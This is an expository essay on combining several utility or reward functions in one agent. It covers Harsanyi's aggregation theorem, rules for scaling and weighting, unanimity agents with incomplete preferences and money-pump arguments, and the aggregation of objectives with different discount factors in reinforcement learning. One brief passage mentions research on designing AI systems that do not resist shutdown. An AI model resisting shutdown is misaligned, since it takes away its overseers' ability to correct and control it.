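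Even if the scales are fixed and the weights are unique, Sen and Weymark would deny that the agent is adding up welfare. The second traveller might be cautious about gambles, so that their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of their welfare. Their utility of 0.6 for B then corresponds to a welfare of 0.36. If the first traveller's utility equals their welfare, total welfare is 1 for A, 0.96 for B and 1 for C. B therefore has the lowest total welfare, although the agent that maximises u1 + u2 ranks it first.

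Harsanyi answered that utility functions measure how important outcomes are to a person, even though economists estimate them from choices between gambles. Luce and Raiffa had already called that inference a fallacy in 1957. Mongin agrees that logic does not support it, and adds that experiments on how strongly people prefer things mostly count against it. He thinks only a normative claim could justify it.

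The example can also illustrate the reply by Fleurbaey and Mongin, whose utilitarian observer accepts Harsanyi's conditions for lotteries. The utilitarian who adds up welfare rates A and C equally and B below them. If they rank lotteries by expected utility, a fair toss between A and C is as good as A, and so better than B. But both travellers prefer B to the toss, since B is worth 0.6 to each and the toss only 0.5. This utilitarian therefore can't satisfy both of Harsanyi's conditions, ranking lotteries by expected utility and respecting preferences that everyone shares.

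Their proof that welfare and utility must then match uses the fact that an extra unit of welfare for Ann raises the total by as much as an extra unit for Bob. The extra unit must therefore raise the observer's utility by the same amount whoever gets it, however well off Ann and Bob already are. By Harsanyi's theorem, the observer's utility is also a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities. Each person's utility must then rise by a constant amount for every extra unit of their welfare, which makes it a straight-line function of welfare. The proof assumes that welfare varies continuously and that one person's welfare can change without the other's.

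*Fair Utilitarianism* cites this argument and work by Adler and Greaves among the recent research that has rehabilitated Harsanyi's approach. But someone who is sure that only welfare counts could instead read the holiday example as a case in which two people's attitudes to risk lead them to agree on an option with less total welfare.

### The same weights for every list of candidates

Sen also objected that Harsanyi's weights can change with the list of candidate value functions, whereas a classical utilitarian decides in advance that everyone counts equally. Harsanyi's 1977 book reached equal weights by requiring the social welfare function to be symmetric. According to Mongin, that step fails because the function is derived in the proof and its form depends on the list, so with a single list it could be symmetric only by chance.

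In his 1994 theorem, Mongin therefore returns to the approach he had taken with Coulhon, a rule that covers every possible list. This rule produces a ranking instead of a utility function, and the order of two options must depend only on their scores. If the rankings also satisfy Harsanyi's conditions and there are at least three outcomes, a single set of weights again works for every list, and it is unique up to a common factor. Strong Pareto makes all the weights positive. Mongin can also state the symmetry condition properly, requiring the ranking to stay the same when people swap utility functions, and this makes the weights equal.

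This answers Sen's complaint, but it doesn't choose the scales. The rule takes utility functions as input, not preferences, so replacing u1 with 10·u1 while keeping the same weights can change the ranking even though nobody's preferences have changed. Mongin proves that, with strong Pareto in place of Pareto indifference, requiring that rescaling one person's utilities never affect the ranking leaves only dictatorships, in which one person's strict preferences always prevail. In the holiday example, if both weights are positive and the agent ranks A above C, multiplying u2 by a large enough number puts C above A, and only a weight of zero on u2 prevents this.

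Mongin also found that, once a rule depends only on scores, the independence axiom is equivalent to a kind of comparison between people in which the ranking must stay the same if everyone's utilities are multiplied by the same number and each person's zero point moves separately. Some critics have concluded that Harsanyi's argument is circular, because it assumes the comparisons it appears to derive. The philosopher John Broome replied that completeness assumes only that some comparison is possible, since an agent that ranks every pair of options must rank those where one person gains and another loses. The theorem then shows what form the comparison takes. Mongin broadly accepts this, although he thinks the hidden assumption is spread over several premises.

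### Four rules for one division

Different rules for setting the scales can lead to quite different decisions. Suppose Ann and Bob must agree on how to divide a sum of money or both get nothing. If Bob gets a fraction a of the money, Ann's utility is 1 − a and Bob's is a to the power 0.4, so each equal increase in his share adds less to his utility than the last. Peitler and Schlag use these functions to compare three of the rules below.

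- Equal range: set each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1, then maximise the sum.
- Equal variance: scale the utilities so that both have the same variance when every split is equally likely, then maximise the sum.
- Nash: maximise the product of the two people's gains, as before.
- Kalai–Smorodinsky: give both people the same fraction of the largest gain each could hope for, and make that fraction as large as possible.

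The table also shows what weight on Bob's utility would give the same split if we maximised the weighted sum with Ann's weight set to 1.

| Rule | Bob's share | Ann's utility | Bob's utility | Implied weight on Bob | Bob's share if the law caps it at half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 22% | 0.78 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 34% |
| Nash | 29% | 0.71 | 0.61 | 1.18 | 29% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 35% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.32 | 25% |
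| Equal variance | 36% | 0.64 | 0.66 | 1.36 | 18% |

Multiplying Bob's utilities by ten changes none of these shares. Under equal range and equal variance, the rescaling cancels out before the utilities are added. Under Nash, every product is multiplied by ten, so the same option still has the largest product. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, the fractions stay the same. According to *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012), the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions treat utilities as numbers without concrete meaning, while a plain utilitarian sum treats them as something real, such as willingness to pay.

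The last column shows how much the shares depend on the available options. Capping Bob's share at half removes no option that any rule had picked, yet three of the four shares change. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, Bob loses because each person gets the same fraction of their best possible utility, and his best falls from 1 to 0.76. Under equal range, the same drop helps him, because dividing his utilities by 0.76 instead of 1 raises his weight by about a third. Under equal variance, the cap halves the spread of Ann's utilities but reduces Bob's by only about a quarter, which shifts weight to Ann.

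Equal variance also depends on which outcomes count as likely. If the only possible outcomes were all the money going to Ann and all of it going to Bob, with equal probability, both utilities would have the same variance and the rule would agree with equal range. The argument for equal variance comes from MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), who imagine people voting by submitting utility functions. Under strong assumptions of ignorance about the other voters, equal variance gives everyone the same chance of changing the result.

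Treutlein (2023) objects in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* that equal variance can leave someone worse off than having no compromise. In his example, two players who might cooperate without being able to communicate have two possible actions each, and without a compromise they get (0, 0). Another outcome is worth −1 to the first player and 3 to the second. The players' utilities have equal variance, so the rule selects that outcome, although the first player would do better to refuse. Their ranges are also equal, so equal range over all four outcomes gives the same result. Peitler and Schlag avoid the problem in bargaining by first excluding anything that is worse for someone than no deal.

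Treutlein would rather choose the outcome with a bargaining solution and derive the weights from that outcome. He also shows that when several agents act separately, and their possible results form a smooth convex set, they must all maximise the same weighted sum, or they could rearrange their efforts so that everyone gained. This gives them a reason to share weights, but it doesn't determine which weights to share.

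### Equal weights from added axioms

Peitler and Schlag treat the choice of scale as part of the problem of combining preferences. They start from five conditions on the agent's ranking. It must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, obey strong Pareto, stay the same when people swap preferences, and ignore preferences about options outside the menu (the set of options currently available). Removing options from the menu must also leave the ranking of the rest unchanged. No rule satisfies all five, much as in Arrow's impossibility theorem, so they weaken the last two, one at a time.

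Their weaker versions use the idea of a comparable option. An option is comparable to a set of others if each person is indifferent between it and some lottery over that set. The lottery can differ from person to person. An option is not comparable if even one person finds it better than all the others, or worse than all of them. If the agent has to ignore only the removal of comparable options, it must add up utilities scaled from 0 for each person's worst option on the menu to 1 for their best. If it has to ignore only preferences about comparable options outside the menu, it must add up utilities scaled from 0 to 1 over all possible options, available or not. Both results assume at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people.

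The equal weights come from options that are best for one person and worst for everyone else, like A and C in the holiday example. Swapping the two travellers' preferences has the same effect as swapping the labels A and C. The axioms imply that the labels make no difference, so the agent must be indifferent between A and C, and the weights are then equal by the formulas for w1 and w2 given earlier. The proof adds such options to an arbitrary menu, finds the weights, and then uses the weakened conditions to remove the added options.

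The set of options that defines the scale can determine whether saving a life scores higher than handing out a few more toys, as an example from Pearce shows. Five kindergarten children face options x and y. Under x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If the scale covers only x and y, one extra toy has the same value as a life, so x scores 4 and y scores 1. If the scale also covers possible outcomes in which each of the other children dies, 1,000 toys is worth nearly 1 to each of the four, so y scores nearly 5 and x still scores 4.

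Peitler and Schlag recommend scaling by everything possible for public policy and by the menu for bargaining, where they think a fair share depends on what people can actually achieve. Scaling by everything possible would keep Bob's share at 22% after the cap, provided that larger shares still counted as possible. They warn that a planner who can tailor the context to each case could justify almost any choice.

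Using the 0–1 scale rather than money can even reverse a policy choice. In their example, a monopolist charges students \$20 and adults \$35, or charges everyone \$30 if a regulator bans separate prices. Total consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay, is \$71,250 with separate prices and \$82,500 with a single price. On a scale where 1 means buying at cost, the single price moves each student from 0.25 to about 0.06 and each adult from 0.25 to about 0.33. Separate prices then score higher if there are equal numbers of students and adults, but the single price scores higher if fewer than about 29% are students. Adding up dollars makes the dollar everyone's common unit, which favours people who would pay more for the same benefit because they are richer.

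### When the candidates are hypotheses about one person

Suppose the doctor thinks there is an 80% chance that the unconscious patient cared most about living long and a 20% chance that they cared most about avoiding pain. Surgery is worth 1 on the first hypothesis and 0 on the second, while palliative care is worth 0 on the first and 1 on the second. If the doctor uses the probabilities as weights, surgery scores 0.8 and palliative care scores 0.2.

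That calculation assumes the stakes are equal under both hypotheses. Suppose instead that the choice of treatment would matter five times as much to the patient if they cared most about pain. Palliative care then scores 0.2 × 5 = 1 and beats surgery. Each weight is a probability multiplied by a choice of scale, and we can infer only the product from the doctor's ranking of treatments. A doctor who thinks the hypotheses are equally likely, but that the stakes are 1.25 times as high if the patient cares most about pain, could also have weights of 0.8 and 1.

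In Anscombe and Aumann's theorem, the person has the same utility function in every state of the world, whether or not it rains, so utilities in different states share a scale. But rival hypotheses about what someone values involve different utility functions by definition, so they don't start with a common scale.

Even so, if the doctor finds a letter that the patient would have been three times as likely to write if they cared most about pain, Bayes' rule triples the weight on that hypothesis relative to the other, however the value functions are scaled. The letter doesn't determine the ratio the doctor started with unless it also describes how strongly the patient felt.

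The rules for dividing money fit this case less well. Equal range gives the same stakes to a hypothesis on which the patient barely cared about the choice and one on which they cared intensely. Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky start from what each party would get without a deal, but a false hypothesis can't walk away or deserve a share. A better starting point may be something that mattered to the patient on both hypotheses. If the doctor judges that a week of nausea would have been equally bad for the patient on both, the difference in value between having that week and not having it can serve as the common unit. Choices between lotteries can't establish that judgement, but the patient's behaviour during earlier illnesses might give the doctor some reason to make it.

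## Can an agent act on unanimity alone and leave the rest unranked?

A designer who can't defend any particular weights might instead build an agent that acts only where the candidates agree. Suppose the holiday example has a fourth destination, D, worth (−5, 7), alongside A (1, 0), B (0.6, 0.6) and C (0, 1). D is far worse than the others for the first traveller and far better for the second.

The travellers have booked B, and an agent can change the booking. If the agent maximises a weighted sum with a weight of 0.5 on each candidate, it switches to D, which scores 1, while B scores 0.6. A unanimity agent switches only to an option that Pareto-dominates the current one. It leaves B and D unranked because D is worse on u1 and B is worse on u2, so it keeps B, and would have kept D if the travellers had booked D.

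Suppose the candidates are rival hypotheses about one person. By switching, the weighted-sum agent loses 5.6 if u1 is right and gains 6.4 if u2 is right, a gain the unanimity agent passes up. With equal chances and comparable scales, switching gains 0.4 on average, but raising the weight on u1 from 0.5 to 0.54 makes B the better choice.

### How the unanimity agent escapes the theorem

The unanimity agent obeys strong Pareto, so if it maximised expected utility it would have to maximise a weighted sum. It doesn't maximise expected utility, because it violates completeness. It satisfies transitivity, since if one lottery scores at least as high as a second on every candidate, and the second at least as high as a third, then the first scores at least as high as the third. It also satisfies independence, because mixing the same third lottery into two others shrinks the gap between them by the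 same factor on every candidate, so no gap changes sign. The agents that cared about equality in an earlier section had to give up either unanimity or independence, whereas this one keeps both and gives up only completeness.

Unranked options are not ties. Suppose B improves slightly, to B+ at (0.7, 0.7). The agent prefers B+ to B but can't rank either against D. If unranked meant equal, B+ and B would both equal D and therefore each other, contradicting the agent's preference for B+. No single utility function can reproduce this pattern.

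Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) uses small improvements of this kind to distinguish indifference from what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if a dollar is added to it. Someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album can't decide between them, and may still be unable to decide when a dollar is added to the egg. An agent with a gap must still act when it faces the choice, but an arbitrary pick doesn't show that it was indifferent.

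### A ranking from a set of utility functions

Shapley and Baucells (1998) and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) showed that a ranking of lotteries can be represented by a convex set of utility functions, even if the ranking is incomplete. The ranking must satisfy transitivity, independence and a version of continuity, and rate every lottery at least as good as itself. One lottery is then at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected utility as the second. The ranking is complete if and only if a single function is enough. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) build on this result in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*.

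Any agent who drops completeness but keeps the other expected utility axioms ranks lotteries as if requiring unanimity among some set of utility functions, even if no second person is involved.

Under unanimity, the pair u1 and u2 gives the same ranking as the set of all mixtures w·u1 + (1 − w)·u2, for w from 0 to 1. If one option scores at least as high as another on both u1 and u2, it also does so on every mixture. The converse holds because the mixtures include u1 and u2. The unanimity agent can therefore be described as considering every weight w and ranking two options only when all the weights agree.

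### Weights as a range

Danan and colleagues extend Harsanyi's theorem to agents of this kind. If the parties have complete preferences and the agent obeys semistrong Pareto, every value function in its set is a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions, with no negative weights. The agent has a convex set of weight lists, where Harsanyi's agent had only one list. That set can range from a single list, which gives a complete ranking, to every non-negative list, which makes the agent follow unanimity alone.

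If u1 has weight w and u2 has weight 1 − w, then A, B and C are still worth w, 0.6 and 1 − w, and D is worth 7 − 12w. The agent prefers one option to another if the first scores at least as high for every w in the range and higher for some. The third column of the table gives the chances of A for which B beats a lottery between A and C.

| Range of w | A, B and C | Lotteries that B beats | B and D |
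|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | unranked | 40% to 60% | unranked |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | unranked | 25% to 75% | unranked |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | B best | all | unranked |
| 0.54 to 0.59 | B best | all | B better |

Narrowing the range of weights from 0–1 to 0.3–0.7 doesn't help the agent rank the sure options, because the range still includes weights that favour A over B and weights that favour C over B. It does let the agent rank more lotteries. With a range of 0.45 to 0.55, neither A nor C can score more than 0.55, so B is the best of the three. D scores anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6, so the agent can't rank it against B. B beats D only if every weight on u1 is above 8/15, or about 0.533.

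A designer who can't justify a weight of exactly 0.5 may be able to justify a range from 0.45 to 0.55, and the theorem shows that an agent using this range is consistent with unanimity. But the endpoints depend on the units of the two scales, just as a single weight does.

### Parties who are undecided themselves

Danan and colleagues also allow the parties to have incomplete preferences. People may be unable to rank some options, or they may have complete preferences that observers have only partly worked out, as with the doctor and the unconscious patient. Each party then has its own set of utility functions. Under semistrong Pareto, every function in the agent's set is a weighted sum that uses one function from each party's set.

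Like the proof of Harsanyi's theorem, this proof works with differences between lotteries. For each party, the differences p − q, where lottery p is at least as good as lottery q, form a cone. Semistrong Pareto requires the agent's cone to contain every difference that lies in all the parties' cones. A duality argument similar to Farkas's lemma then shows that the agent's utility functions must lie in the sum of the cones that the parties' utility functions generate, or on the boundary of that sum.

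The theorem assumes that the sum of the cones includes its boundary, which always holds when a finite list of functions generates each party's set. Without this assumption, the theorem can fail. Danan and colleagues give an example with four outcomes in which one person has infinitely many utility functions, which fill out a disc. The agent obeys semistrong Pareto, but its utility function is not a weighted sum of any of the parties' functions. Weighted sums can approximate it as closely as one likes, but only with weights that grow without limit.

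Pareto indifference alone allows a stranger result, in which one person's candidate functions can receive weights of opposite sign. Suppose there are four outcomes, person 1 has the utility function (1, 1, 0, 0), and person 2 has two candidate functions, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1, 0). No two different lotteries leave both people indifferent, so Pareto indifference places no constraint on the agent. The agent can therefore have the utility function (4, 1, 1, 0), which is person 1's function plus twice person 2's first function minus the second. No single function for person 2 would produce this result. The last three outcomes fix both people's weights at 1, so person 2's utility for the first outcome would have to be 3, which is outside the range of −1 to 1 between their two candidate functions.

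Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, found a different weakness in the 2015 result. Suppose each traveller now holds u1, u2 and every mixture of them, so neither can rank A against C. An agent with u1 as its only utility function still obeys semistrong Pareto, because u1 agrees with every comparison the two travellers can make. The 2015 theorem therefore allows the agent to discard u2, which both travellers consider plausible, and send them to A. Under Harsanyi's original theorem, by contrast, if everyone has the same utility function, an agent that isn't indifferent to everything must share it, up to the choice of zero and unit.

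Their remedy is a second unanimity rule, which they call Pareto\*. If no party rates lottery X at least as high as lottery Y, the agent must not do so either. Neither traveller rates A at least as high as C, or C at least as high as A, so the agent must leave the pair unranked. The rule also applies when some people prefer one policy to another and the rest can't rank the two. The usual Pareto rules don't apply there, because not everyone has the preference. But nobody thinks the second policy is at least as good as the first, so under Pareto\* the agent can't think so either.

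Kurata and Nakamura's theorem runs in the opposite direction to the 2015 one. Semistrong Pareto requires every function in the agent's set to come from some combination of the parties' functions, whereas Pareto\* requires every combination to be used. For any choice of one function from each party's set, the agent's set must contain a weighted sum of those functions, with no negative weights and at least one positive. This condition is enough for Pareto\*. If no party rates p at least as high as q, each party has a function on which q scores higher. The agent's set contains a weighted sum of those functions, and q scores higher on that too, so the agent doesn't rate p at least as high as q.

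The converse assumes that there is a pair of outcomes that every function of every party ranks the same way. No two of the four destinations form such a pair, but a destination and a cancelled trip that both travellers would hate could. If all the parties have the same set of value functions, an agent that obeys both rules must have that set too.

How attractive Pareto\* is depends on why the parties are undecided. If they really can't choose, the rule stops the agent from attributing preferences to them that they don't have. If the sets only reflect what observers don't yet know about the parties' preferences, new evidence can shrink the sets, and the rule then applies to the smaller ones. When every party has complete preferences, there is only one combination of their value functions, so the rule requires only that the agent's set contain one weighted sum of them. It doesn't help a designer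 choose between weights ranging from 0.3 to 0.7 and weights ranging from 0.45 to 0.55.

### What the gaps cost

The unanimity agent's behaviour depends on where it starts. It keeps whichever of B and D the travellers have already booked, so it protects the first traveller from a switch to D but not from a travel agent who booked D by mistake. *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (Gerasimou, 2012) uses incomplete preferences to explain similar behaviour in people, who often stick with what they have or put off choosing.

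The agent can also become paralysed, because each new candidate can only remove comparisons. Once D is available, no two of the four sure destinations are ranked. If some candidate is the exact opposite of u1, the agent can approve only changes that leave the value of u1 unchanged.

More worryingly, a series of choices that each look reasonable can leave everyone worse off. An agent that picks arbitrarily between unranked options could swap B for D, then swap D for B with a booking fee that costs each traveller 0.1. The travellers would end up with (0.5, 0.5) when they could have kept (0.6, 0.6). Philosophers call this a money pump, and the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a sequence of this form in 1997. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses arguments of this kind to defend every axiom of expected utility, including completeness.

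An agent that switches only when every candidate value function counts the switch as an improvement avoids this trap, because it never gives up B for D. But it makes the opposite mistake if it starts with the (0.5, 0.5) version of B and is offered D. It refuses, even if the next offer would have been to exchange D for B without the fee.

### Would a committee negotiate its way to a weighted sum?

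In an earlier post, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth defended agents of this second kind. He modelled them as committees of utility maximisers in which every member has a veto, and gave financial markets as an example. He later changed his mind, and in *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that such a committee has a reason to complete its preferences. In their example, John and David share a pizza and value the toppings as follows.

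| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David share a mushroom pizza, and people occasionally offer to swap it for another kind. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't reach pepperoni by way of anchovy. Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract giving up these vetoes.

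Whether this is fair depends on how often each offer comes. Suppose that in 30% of cases they hold mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and in 60% of cases they hold anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If both always waive their vetoes, John gains 0.9 on average and David gains nothing. They can solve this by randomising. If John always gives way and David gives way half the time, 30% of cases move into anchovy and 30% move out of it. Overall, this turns mushroom into pepperoni in 30% of cases, and each of them gains 0.3.

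Wentworth and Lorell claim that, in general, whenever a committee prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either, some randomised contract shifts probability from the worse option to the better and leaves the third as likely as before. If there is no such trio, the committee's preferences already fit a utility function. They conclude that only a utility maximiser has nothing to gain from a further contract. They present the argument as intuitive, not rigorous, and list several gaps in it. The members ignore future offers when they trade but consider them when they sign the contract, which makes more sense if somebody else, such as a designer, sets the preferences in advance. The value of holding a particular pizza can change over time. And if John and David expect different offers, there may be no contract that both find attractive.

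The question interests AI researchers because Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down. That proposal may not work if capable agents tend to complete their preferences.

### Does any theorem force completeness?

Thornley's 2023 post argues that no theorem shows that an agent with incomplete preferences is liable to make dominated choices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume completeness, so their theorem implies nothing about an agent without it. Arguments about bets that guarantee a loss constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does connect undominated choices with expected utility, but it also assumes complete preferences. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms rely on completeness too, so the case for expected utility depends on his argument for completeness.

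Thornley answers that argument with a policy under which the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has turned down. In the example with the booking fee, an agent that has given up B for D must then refuse B with the fee, which it may do because it doesn't prefer that to D. Thornley shows that the policy never forces the agent to act against a preference if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it plans ahead. Such an agent only takes a path that leaves at least one option no worse than anything it turned down, so the policy always allows some option. The policy also can't rule out an option that the agent prefers to every allowed one. The ruled-out option would be worse than something the agent turned down, so by transitivity the allowed options would be too, and the policy would have ruled them out as well.

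The pizza problem requires something more, because there the committee misses an improvement. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes an agent that compares whole plans. It discards any plan that another available plan beats and chooses freely among the rest, breaking later ties so that it never settles for something worse than an earlier alternative. If John and David know they will be offered anchovy and then pepperoni, both prefer accepting the two offers to keeping mushroom, so they need no contract. The rule adapts one that Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, proposed for single choices. Petersen proves that an agent following the adapted rule avoids dominated plans, even when chance events affect the outcome. Kaivanto (2016), in *Ensemble Prospectism*, instead ranks options by considering every way of completing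 the agent's preferences, and claims that this approach is also immune to one kind of money pump.

Wentworth objected that Petersen's agent chooses a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once it walks towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but both directions were open to it. He accepts that unforeseen options can force some choices, but argues that the effect is limited because the agent can always choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are groups of mutually comparable options. That result assumes that comparability is transitive, which it isn't in the pizza example, where sausage is comparable with both mushroom and anchovy but those two aren't comparable with each other.

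Part of the disagreement is explained by the convexity result in *A fungibility theorem*, which shows that an undominated plan maximises some weighted sum if the agent can randomise. With all four destinations available, keeping B maximises the weighted sum for any weight on u1 between 0.533 and 0.6, and keeping D does so for any weight up to 0.533. So Wentworth is right that an undominated agent looks like a weighted-sum maximiser within a single problem. But the weights that fit a unanimity agent depend on where it starts, and it need not use the same weights in the next problem. *Let’s look for coherence theorems*, a follow-up to Thornley's post, also reports a proof that the general claim is false. Even on Wentworth and Lorell's account, the members have to bargain over which complete ranking to adopt, which again means choosing weights.

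### What an agreed improvement guarantees

Suppose there is a true utility function u\* = a1·u1 + … + an·un plus a constant, with no negative coefficients. This includes the case where u\* is itself one of the candidates. If a new option scores at least as high as the current one on every candidate, the difference on u\* is a sum of nonnegative terms. So switching can't lower expected value under u\*, even if nobody knows the coefficients. The same holds after any number of such switches, since the score on each candidate never falls below where it started.

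If u\* is not a combination of this kind, Farkas's lemma implies that some switch between lotteries scores at least as high on every candidate but lower on u\*. Suppose destination B has malaria, which neither u1 nor u2 reflects, and the true function assigns 1 to A and C and 0 to B. The travellers currently hold a fair coin toss between A and C, which scores 0.5 on both candidates. Switching to B raises both scores by 0.1, so the unanimity agent approves it, and the true value falls from 1 to 0. Every weighted-sum agent with positive weights makes the same mistake, because it accepts every switch that raises the score on all candidates.

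If u\* is always within δ of a non-negative combination, an agreed switch can lower u\* by at most 2δ, because the combination can't fall and u\* is at most δ away from it before and after. This bound doesn't help in the malaria example. The nearest such combination there is a constant 0.5, so δ is 0.5 and the bound allows a loss of 1, the largest possible.

The guarantee also weakens as the agent narrows its range of weights. With w between 0.45 and 0.55, the agent would move the travellers from A to B, because B scores higher for every weight in the range. If u1 is the true function, the move lowers the value by 0.4. An agent that uses the full range from 0 to 1 would have stayed at A.

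## Does the result carry over to learned rewards and long-running tasks?

Harsanyi's theorem applies to comparisons of lotteries at a single moment and takes the candidates as given. AI systems with several objectives usually act over many steps, and developers often have to learn the objectives from people's judgements. Either difference can break the link between respecting unanimity and adding the candidates with fixed weights.

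### Adding rewards with fixed weights

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the current state, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, so the total value of the rewards r0, r1, r2, … is r0 + γ·r1 + γ²·r2 + …. With a factor of 0.9, a reward one step from now is worth 90% of the same reward now.

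A developer with several reward functions usually trains the system on their weighted sum, with fixed weights. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) calls this practice ubiquitous, and says it is easy to implement and makes the relative importance of the objectives easy to read.

The theorem supports the practice if the objectives and the system all rank policies by expected value using the same probabilities, and the system obeys Pareto indifference. The next sections drop the assumption of shared probabilities.

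A developer who adds up rewards needs one more assumption, because the theorem adds up values. If the objectives share a discount factor, adding up rewards gives the same result as adding up values. If they don't, the rewards at step t have weights of w1·γ1^t for the first objective and w2·γ2^t for the second, so the ratio between the weights changes at every step. According to *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023), earlier work on combining tasks assumed equal discounting without justifying it.

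### The procrastinator

Pitis illustrates the problem with an agent that can either work or play each day. Playing earns 0.5 on the play objective, which has a discount factor of 0.5 because the pleasure of play is mostly immediate. Working earns 0.3 on the work objective, which has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two values with equal weights.

| Plan | Play value | Work value | Total |
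|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But if the agent adds the values with equal weights again each day, it faces the same table each time and always plays, which is the worst of the four plans.

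The agent changes its plan for the second day without learning anything new. On the first day, it values the second day's play at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the second day's work at 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so it plans to work. On the second day, both weights are back at 1, so it values play at 0.5 and work at 0.3, and it plays. This violates time consistency, which *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) defines as the requirement that a policy optimal at the start stays optimal at every later decision point.

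### Why one fixed sum is impossible

Pitis proved that objectives with different discount factors can't, in general, be combined into a single reward that depends only on the current state and action. The options in the proof are prospects, each consisting of a starting state and a policy to follow from there, and lotteries over prospects. There are four conditions:

- Each objective, and the agent, satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
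- Each objective, and the agent, is dynamically consistent. It prefers "take action a, then follow policy Π" to "take action a, then follow policy Λ" exactly when it prefers Π to Λ after taking a.
- The agent obeys Pareto indifference.
- The agent has a ranking for every set of objectives that meets the first two conditions, and each objective can make a difference to that ranking. The second part rules out weights of zero.

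The first two conditions imply the recursive formula of reinforcement learning, in which the value of taking action a and then following Π is R + γ·V. Here R is a reward, γ is a discount factor and V is the value of following Π from the next state. R and γ can depend on the state and the action.

Suppose there are two objectives. Let D1 and D2 be how much better Π is than Λ on each objective, measured after the agent takes action a. We can calculate in two ways how much better "a, then Π" is than "a, then Λ" for the agent.

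If we apply Harsanyi's theorem before the action, the agent's difference in value is w1·γ1·D1 + w2·γ2·D2, a weighted sum of the objectives' own differences, each discounted one step by that objective's discount factor. The immediate rewards cancel because the action is the same. If we instead apply the recursive formula to the agent first and Harsanyi's theorem after the action, the difference is γ·(w1·D1 + w2·D2), where γ is the agent's own discount factor.

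The two answers must be equal for every pair of policies. If a pair has D1 = 0 and D2 ≠ 0, then w2·γ2 = w2·γ, so γ = γ2. Similarly, if a pair has D2 = 0 and D1 ≠ 0, then γ = γ1. The two objectives must therefore have the same discount factor, but the fourth condition allows their discount factors to differ.

Such pairs exist when the objectives rank three policies in opposite orders. Some lottery between the other two policies is as good as the middle one on the first objective, but it takes a different lottery between them to match the middle one on the second, unless the objectives are symmetric about it.

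If the discount factors are equal, the argument produces no conflict, and Pitis regards the theorem as a justification for fixed weights in that case. If they differ, a conflict can arise even when the rewards are equal. In an example from *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026), Alice and Bob receive the same rewards but have discount factors of 2/3 and 1/3. The best joint plan is to stay in one state for a certain number of steps and then move, so the agent has to remember how long it has been there.

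### One extra number per objective

The second calculation assumed that the action leaves the weights unchanged. Pitis drops this assumption and lets the weights depend on the history. The two calculations then agree if each objective's weight is multiplied at every step by its own discount factor, up to a common scaling of all the weights. With equal starting weights and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the weights change as follows.

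| Steps taken | Weight, factor 0.9 | Weight, factor 0.5 | Shares of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% and 50% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 64% and 36% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 76% and 24% |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 85% and 15% |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.001 | 99.7% and 0.3% |

With these weights, the procrastinator plays on the first day and works on the second, as planned, because it still compares 0.25 with 0.27. The advantage of work then grows every day. The discount factors fix the schedule of these weights in advance, whereas the weights in a later section depend on how well each party predicted events.

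An agent could keep track of the weights by storing its whole history, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. In Pitis's solution, the agent instead stores one number per objective. Each number starts at 1, and at every step the agent multiplies it by γi/γ, the objective's discount factor divided by the agent's own. If the procrastinator's own discount factor is 0.9, the number for work stays at 1 and the number for play shrinks to 5/9 of its previous value each day. If the state includes these numbers, the reward again depends only on the current state and action.

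The theorem doesn't determine the agent's discount factor, which could equal the highest factor among the objectives or whatever value keeps the weights adding up to 1. This choice multiplies all the weights by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which future the agent prefers from any given history, but it does affect comparisons between futures that follow different histories. Pitis treats the choice as an open ethical question and warns against accepting a method just because it seems to work.

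### How long should the first day's preferences rule?

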